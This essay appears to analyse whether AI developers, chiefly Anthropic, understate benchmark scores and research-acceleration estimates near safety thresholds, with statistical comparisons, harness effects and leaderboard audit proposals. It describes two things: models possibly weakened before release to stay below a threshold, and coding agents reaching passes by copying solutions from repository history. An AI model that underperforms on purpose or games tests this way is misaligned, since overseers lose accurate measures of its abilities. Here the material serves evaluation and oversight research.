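A dated internal result would be the most direct evidence of whether a developer deliberately understated a score. If Anthropic had recorded a 73% score for Opus 5 at the same settings before July 24, and someone chose to publish an older 68.8% without giving a reason, deliberate understatement would be hard to deny. Records of five runs averaging 68.8%, with nothing higher, would rule it out for this case. Evaluators inside the company could check this in an afternoon if they had access to the logs.

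Without internal records, outsiders can compare their scores with the developer's across many benchmarks. Differences in machines and harnesses should make the developer's score higher on some benchmarks and lower on others, as happens for Anthropic on the three command-line tests. Deliberate understatement should put the developer's scores below outsiders' on abilities that bring a company trouble, such as hacking or AI research, but not on abilities that sell subscriptions. It might also leave an unusual number of results just below a threshold. DeepSWE measures ordinary software engineering, which Anthropic's customers pay for, so a lower score from the developer there doesn't fit the pattern expected from deliberate understatement.

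A company might also make the model itself weaker before release. Outside testers would then measure the same low score as the developer, so the published score would be accurate for the released model.

### A threshold just out of reach

The motive to report a low figure is easier to test on Anthropic's research threshold, where a low estimate could postpone obligations and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. In November 2026, METR and Anthropic published estimates close to the threshold, and Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of understating how close it was.

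Under Anthropic's rules, as described in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company can reach the threshold with a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, which nobody in this dispute thinks has happened. It can also reach the threshold by doubling its pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" such a doubling for the threshold to apply.

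Doubling each researcher's output may not double a company's progress, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power, for example. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, calculated from Anthropic's figures on merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Even if that is correct, Anthropic's progress may have less than doubled.

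METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. People often repeat this as the amount by which AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one:

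1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

The rule doesn't require AI to produce the whole doubling, so the 1.9 is still the number to compare with 2.

On November 9, four days after METR's report, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz responded in thezvi that readers were being "gaslit". His post quotes a point estimate of 1.88, apparently Anthropic's own, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted the trend 100 times, 32 fits gave 2 or more. Mowshowitz argues that a company can't confidently claim its model is below a threshold when the company's own method puts the model above it about a third of the time.

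Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened parts of Mythos 5.2 to stay below 2, because the early version that METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. This is speculation, since models often change in the last weeks before release, and safety training or a cheaper configuration could have had the same effect.

Several points favor Anthropic. The card covers one model, while METR's estimate drew on a stronger unreleased one. Mowshowitz concedes this but considers the two models close in ability. METR warned that it might be overstating the acceleration, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also listed reasons it might be understating the acceleration. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to 1.7 in the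 Haiku 5.5 card. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

Then, on November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that the prospectus and the system card can both be true, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company's research is heading. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who read only the system card would have thought Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

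The prospectus is the best evidence that Anthropic didn't plan to hide the acceleration, since a company determined to stay below the line would not have announced the next day that it had crossed it. But this evidence isn't conclusive. Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus, and no such pressure applies to a system card, so Anthropic may have admitted in the filing what it would have preferred to leave vague.

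A similar disagreement had arisen over Anthropic's risk report in August, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which also saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

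Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but Anthropic did not disclose in it how close the figure was to 2. This understatement is worse than a low DeepSWE score because nobody outside could have discovered it without Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it the private report and let it publish the 1.97, although Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information.

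METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but left METR free to share its main conclusions about risk. According to Zinner, the redactions covered forecasts for future models, which readers would need to judge a decision based on expectations. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence.

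These documents suggest that Anthropic tends to give itself the benefit of the doubt when a number is close to a threshold, but they don't show that it invented or suppressed a measurement. The two sides have practically the same estimates for November, 1.88 and 1.9, but disagree about whether an uncertain number just below 2 should count as 2. That is a judgment about a safety threshold, not a difference in benchmark scores. On DeepSWE, the two sides have different measurements and no threshold to argue about, so Anthropic's conduct in November is at most weak evidence about why it reported 68.8% in July.

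## How to update on an announced score

On launch day, the only coding score a reader has comes from the company selling the model. How far to trust it depends on how closely earlier announced scores matched outside tests, and on how much scores differ between testers who have done nothing wrong.

### How well reported scores have held up

The clearest record comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI took one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best one it had tested itself, and compared its own score with the one the developer had published. (Mistral had published none, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's score that the company had endorsed.)

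| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | −1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | −1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | +0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | −2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | −0.4 | 2.7 |
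| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | +2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error. None of the results exceeded 1 in either direction, and a difference is significant at the usual 5% level only above 1.96. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overestimate their scores systematically.

But the test was lenient. The standard errors are so large that a developer's score failed only if it differed from Epoch AI's by at least 3.9 to 6.3 points, depending on the model, and a gap of 4.8 points would have passed for six of the eight models. The errors are large mainly because they include differences in difficulty between questions, which cancel out when the two scores are compared, as they did on DeepSWE. The gaps themselves are better evidence. They average −0.7 points, and the largest is 2.8.

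Larger gaps do occur on this test. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. The comparison of eight models left out this version because Opus 4.1 represented Anthropic.

GPQA Diamond is a weak guide to how much the test setup affects agentic coding scores, because a GPQA tester chooses little beyond the prompt wording and a few sampling settings. When Epoch AI varied both for an open OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about the same spread as it got from rerunning a single setup. On agentic tests, the harness alone can move a score by more than ten points, and the programming interface can matter too. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

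*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, made a wider comparison using 194 pairs of reported and outside scores. The reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. If the pairs are independent, that interval implies that the gaps for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the average is a poor guide to the gap for any one model.

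That average is also less reliable than its interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This* reports that a language model did much of the matching and that an audit of the project found 27 methodological issues. It also calls a difference of 0.2 points typical of the overall average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. Still, the average gap was negative in both comparisons, so a reader who knows nothing else about a score should expect it to be slightly high.

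### Combining the two DeepSWE scores

The two DeepSWE scores for Claude Opus 5 can be treated as two imperfect measurements of the same quantity. A simple model splits each score into three parts:

score = θ + s + e.

Here θ is the model's ability under a reference setup, meaning the average of the setups that competent testers might reasonably choose. The setup effect, s, is how much one tester's harness, limits, machines and scoring rules raise or lower the score relative to that average. The run noise, e, changes every time the tester repeats the test. If s and e are independent, the variance of a score around θ is

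V = (standard deviation of s)² + (standard deviation of e)².

Now suppose a reader combines the reported score and the outside score, giving the reported one a weight w and the outside one 1 − w. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a variance of

w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂.

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to w is zero, or 2wV₁ = 2(1 − w)V₂. Solving for w gives

w = V₂ / (V₁ + V₂) = (1/V₁) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂).

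Each score therefore gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, which is why statisticians call the result an inverse-variance average.

For Opus 5, the shortcut formula gives run noise of about 2 points for each party. The setup effect is harder to estimate, but experiments with harnesses suggest its rough size. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks and measured how far each score was from the model's average. The standard deviation was 1.4 points in OpenClaw, the steadiest harness, and 4.7 in Claude Code.

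Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt passed. That sounds negligible, but a pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 0.25, so 0.3% can correspond to a standard deviation of

√(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 points

in the score. One of the three models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a harness called Pi than in the other two. Gorinova and colleagues also cite swings of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between standard and custom harnesses on SWE-bench Verified.

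A setup effect of 4 points is therefore a reasonable guess, since machines, time limits and rules for crashes add to whatever the harness does. Each score then has a variance of 2² + 4² = 20, so the two get equal weight:

(68.8 + 73.6) / 2 = 71.2%.

The standard error is √(20/2), or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 77%. Without setup effects, the interval would be 68.4% to 74.0%.

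Setup effects account for 16 of the 20 units of variance, so more runs of the same two setups would help very little. If Anthropic and Datacurve each ran four times as many attempts, the standard error would fall only to 2.9 points. Adding two testers with independent setups would reduce it to 2.2. If the run-noise variance were half as large, as the earlier estimate for DeepSWE suggested, the standard error would still be 3.0.

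Run noise is also the part that outsiders can measure most easily. *DeltaSelect* (2026) estimates it by repeatedly drawing one of the four outcomes that Datacurve publishes for each task. But all four come from the same setup, so this method can't show how a different setup would have changed the score.

On launch day, a reader who had only Anthropic's 68.8% should have estimated Opus 5's score at between 60% and 78%. Datacurve's score was well inside that range. After seeing both scores, the reader should raise the estimate by 2.4 points, half the gap between the two.

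The estimate changes if the reader wants to know how Opus 5 performs in Datacurve's setup specifically. Datacurve's score then differs from the target only by run noise, so its variance falls to 4. Anthropic's score differs from the target by both parties' setup effects and its own run noise, so its variance rises to 16 + 16 + 4 = 36. Datacurve's score therefore gets nine-tenths of the weight, and the estimate becomes 73.1%, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

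Two of the model's assumptions could be wrong. First, if both parties used mini-SWE-agent, the effects of their setups partly overlap, and averaging can't remove the shared error. Second, developers' setups may favour their own models. Other developers' DeepSWE scores were within a point of Datacurve's, though, and that record is more relevant here than SPAR's average gap of five points across 15 mostly unrelated benchmarks. If SPAR's average did apply, the reader should lower Anthropic's score before averaging.

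### One large gap among many

People discuss the Opus 5 gap because it is large, and among enough comparisons some gap always will be. Suppose that gaps average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 points. A gap of 4.8 points is then 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and 11.5% of gaps are at least that large. Among 20 pairs of models and benchmarks,

20 × 0.115 ≈ 2.3

would reach 4.8 points with nobody understating anything. The chance of at least one is 91%, and the largest of the 20 would typically be about 7.5 points.

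These numbers depend on the assumed average and spread of the gaps. The seven gaps in the earlier table for SWE-Bench Pro have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the 4 assumed here, but they average −1.8. With that average, about one pair in 20 would reach +4.8. Under the model in the previous section, the gaps would be wider because each score has its own setup effect and run noise. Their standard deviation would be √(20 + 20), or 6.3 points, and four or five pairs in 20 would reach +4.8.

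Bayes' rule converts this into a statement about intent. Let D mean that the developer deliberately understated the score, and G that the gap is at least 4.8 points. Then

P(D | G) = P(G | D) P(D) / [P(G | D) P(D) + P(G | not D) P(not D)].

Suppose a reader starts with a 2% belief in deliberate understatement, which seems reasonable given how much developers gain from high scores. Suppose also that a developer who did understate a score would produce a gap this large half the time. With the 11.5% from above, the result is

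(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.115 × 0.98) ≈ 8%.

The gap makes deliberate understatement about four times as likely as before, but still unlikely. Other assumptions give higher figures.

| Belief before | Chance of the gap if deliberate | Chance of the gap otherwise | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 11.5% | 8% |
| 2% | 100% | 11.5% | 15% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 11.5% | 33% |

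Even a reader who starts at 10% should still think an innocent explanation twice as likely.

All four rows assume that the reader picked the pair before seeing its gap. Someone who hears only that at least one of 20 gaps reached 4.8 points learns much less. At least one gap would be that large 91% of the time if no developer had understated anything, and 95% of the time if one had understated a single score. If the reader had thought there was a 2% chance that one of the 20 scores was deliberately low, that probability should rise only to 2.1%.

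### Ranking models

A reader comparing two models should use scores from one tester who ran both in the same setup. Subtracting one score from the other then removes any setup effect the models share. GPT-5.6 Sol led Opus 5 by 3.9 points on DeepSWE in Anthropic's launch table, but Opus 5 leads by less than a point on Datacurve's leaderboard. A reader can reasonably conclude that the two are about level on this benchmark.

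Launch tables rarely meet this standard. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models in a common setup for only eight of the reports, and took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports for 22. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation.

However, a common setup affects some models' scores more than others'. In *ShellBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points lower in Claude Code than its average over the five harnesses, so a ranking based only on Claude Code would place it too low. A harness like OpenClaw, which shifted most models' scores by similar amounts, is a safer choice.

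The test environment also has to keep agents from looking up the solutions. Superconductor, a company that compares coding agents, corrected its ranking after checking work logs and blocking access to solutions in the repository history. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from eighth place to sixteenth.

Even a clean ranking holds only for the tasks in the benchmark. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both at extra-high effort, on each DeepSWE task. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and Opus 4.8 on 22, and they tied on 34. Luu, a programmer, found that at most one of the four Rust tasks on which the models differed resembled Luu's own work from the past year, and called the overall score personally meaningless.

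That goes too far as a verdict on the benchmark, because GPT-5.5 is clearly better at this kind of task. If the two models were equally likely to win each task that wasn't a tie, a split as lopsided as 57 to 22 would occur about once in 10,000 tries. But Luu is right that the lead may not carry over to other work. Liu and Han cite an analysis in which the choice of agent explained less than 3% of the variation in outcomes, while the match between agent and task explained 7% to 23%. A company choosing a model would learn more by testing the candidates on 30 of its own recent bugs than by looking at a two-point difference on a leaderboard.

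### Estimating what a model can do

The highest score that doesn't depend on copied or memorised answers is a better guide to what a model can do than an average of the scores. A model can fail a task it is able to solve, for example because time runs out or the harness corrupts its edits, but it can rarely pass a well-tested task that it is unable to solve. A score without copied or memorised answers is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

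For Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the best candidate is Cursor's sealed 73.0%, not the 87.1% that included copied fixes. For Opus 5 on DeepSWE, it is Datacurve's 73.6%, because the tasks have no published fixes to copy or remember. Luck can still raise the highest score, and is likely to raise it more when there are more scores to choose from, so the reader should subtract something for run noise. Datacurve's run has a standard error of about 1.5 points, counting only variation between reruns, so a cautious floor is about 71%.

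The floor applies to passing tests, which is only part of a programmer's job. METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, some for poor style and some because they broke other code or did not fix the bug.

When maintainers reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR adjusted for this inconsistency and found that the maintainers' approval rate for AI work was about 24 points lower than the benchmark score. METR does not treat this gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the problems.

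*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the benchmarks' own documentation. It examines nine benchmarks from the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough documentation, seven measure success by the share of tasks passed. Such a score does not show that a model can work out requirements, design a system or review someone else's code.

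### Forecasts and safety thresholds

A forecaster or regulator also has to consider what a model will be able to do once people have learned to use it better, because the score it is known to reach may rise a lot without any change to the model.

The most extreme recent example comes from outside coding. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness at maximum effort, for $26,098. In OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. It still scored 96.7% in that harness with its reasoning effort set to none.

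Both scores are accurate for their setups. But someone who used the 62.7% to decide whether Astra was safe to release would have underestimated it by 37 points, and the better setup was cheaper to run. Few coding scores will change that much. A more typical example is Opus 5 on FrontierCode, where an added instruction recovered most of the points it had lost at high effort.

For a safety threshold, the reader should therefore add an allowance for better elicitation to the highest clean score. Suppose a company has promised extra precautions once a model can solve 80% of some coding test, and the best clean score so far is 73.6%. If a better harness could add the 4 to 10 points that Gorinova and colleagues mention, the model can actually solve between about 78% and 84%. The company should prepare the precautions now, because by the time it measures 80%, others may already have been getting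 more than that from the model. Acting late is also the worse mistake, since late precautions may fail to prevent harm, while precautions that come a few months early waste some money.

To forecast progress, a forecaster should fit the trend to scores from one unchanged setup and add the allowance for elicitation afterwards, because a trend through the published scores also includes any improvement in the harness. Practical usefulness may also grow more slowly than the scores. METR estimated that maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points and METR calls the evidence weak.

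### A checklist for announced scores

1. Check that both scores are for the same model version, benchmark edition and scoring rule. If they aren't, there is no gap to explain.
2. Find out who ran the test. A score copied from another company's table adds no new evidence.
3. Look for the harness, reasoning effort and time limits. If the developer names none of them, allow for a setup effect of about 4 points in either direction.
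4. Look for the number of attempts, and whether the score is their average or the best of them.
5. Ask whether the model could have looked up or remembered the answers. If a score from a sealed environment exists, use that one.
6. Count the tasks. A model that solves 75% of OpenAI's 477-task subset of SWE-bench Verified would score between about 71.5% and 76% on all 500, depending on the missing 23.
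7. Check how the tester counted crashes, refusals and work by a fallback model.
8. Ask how many other comparisons somebody looked through before showing you this one.

Few announcements contain enough detail to answer more than half of these questions.

### Whether leaderboards should publish an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants to make such details compulsory. The article, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed. The record would also list details that the hidden tests require but the instructions omit, the steps taken against leaked answers, and the remaining uncertainty. The leaderboard would publish a separate score for any tasks that were cleaner than the rest.

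Ganhotra's main evidence is that OpenAI recommended and then abandoned two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Both times it published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else could recalculate a model's score without the broken tasks. Ganhotra also points out that developers already print warnings about memorisation under scores they still announce. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic did it for Opus 4.7 on three versions of SWE-bench.

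The proposal would have helped most with Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A leak check on the test containers could have revealed the repository history before anyone published a score, and a list of unstated requirements would have made 87.1% look suspicious at once. The proposal would have helped little with Opus 5 on DeepSWE, where the unanswered questions are about Anthropic's harness, time limits and treatment of crashes. Ganhotra's list mostly describes the benchmark, not the individual run. Gorinova and colleagues come closer to supplying the missing information by proposing that leaderboards require the versions of the model, harness, test environment and dataset with every submission.

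Parts of both proposals are already in use. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires five attempts at every task and the default limits on time and memory. The benchmark also publishes submission logs and penalises agents that fetch solutions from the internet. A Princeton leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists the cost and number of runs for each agent, links to records of the attempts, and marks results its team has reproduced. Auditing the tasks takes more work, but AI agents can do some of it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks individual tasks for hidden dependencies, gaps in the instructions and weak grading.

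The strongest objection is that publishing a full audit trail would damage the benchmark. Transcripts of successful attempts contain solutions, and a list of unstated requirements reveals what the hidden tests check. Both would end up in training data. Leaderboard operators could avoid this by publishing their methods and totals immediately and sharing task-level material only with approved auditors until the benchmark is retired. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors until then, but that is better than having nobody check.

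Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal test called Expert-SWE without describing its tasks or how it had checked them. Companies are most likely to resist this part of the proposal, because a private test can reveal what they are training their models to do. An audit would also add the most here, since nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

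For public benchmarks, developers could start by publishing a file with the task number and outcome of each attempt (passed, failed, crashed, timed out or refused). Anthropic's DeepSWE score for Opus 5 summarises 565 attempts. A file listing them would reveal no solutions and would take up less space than one page of the system card.
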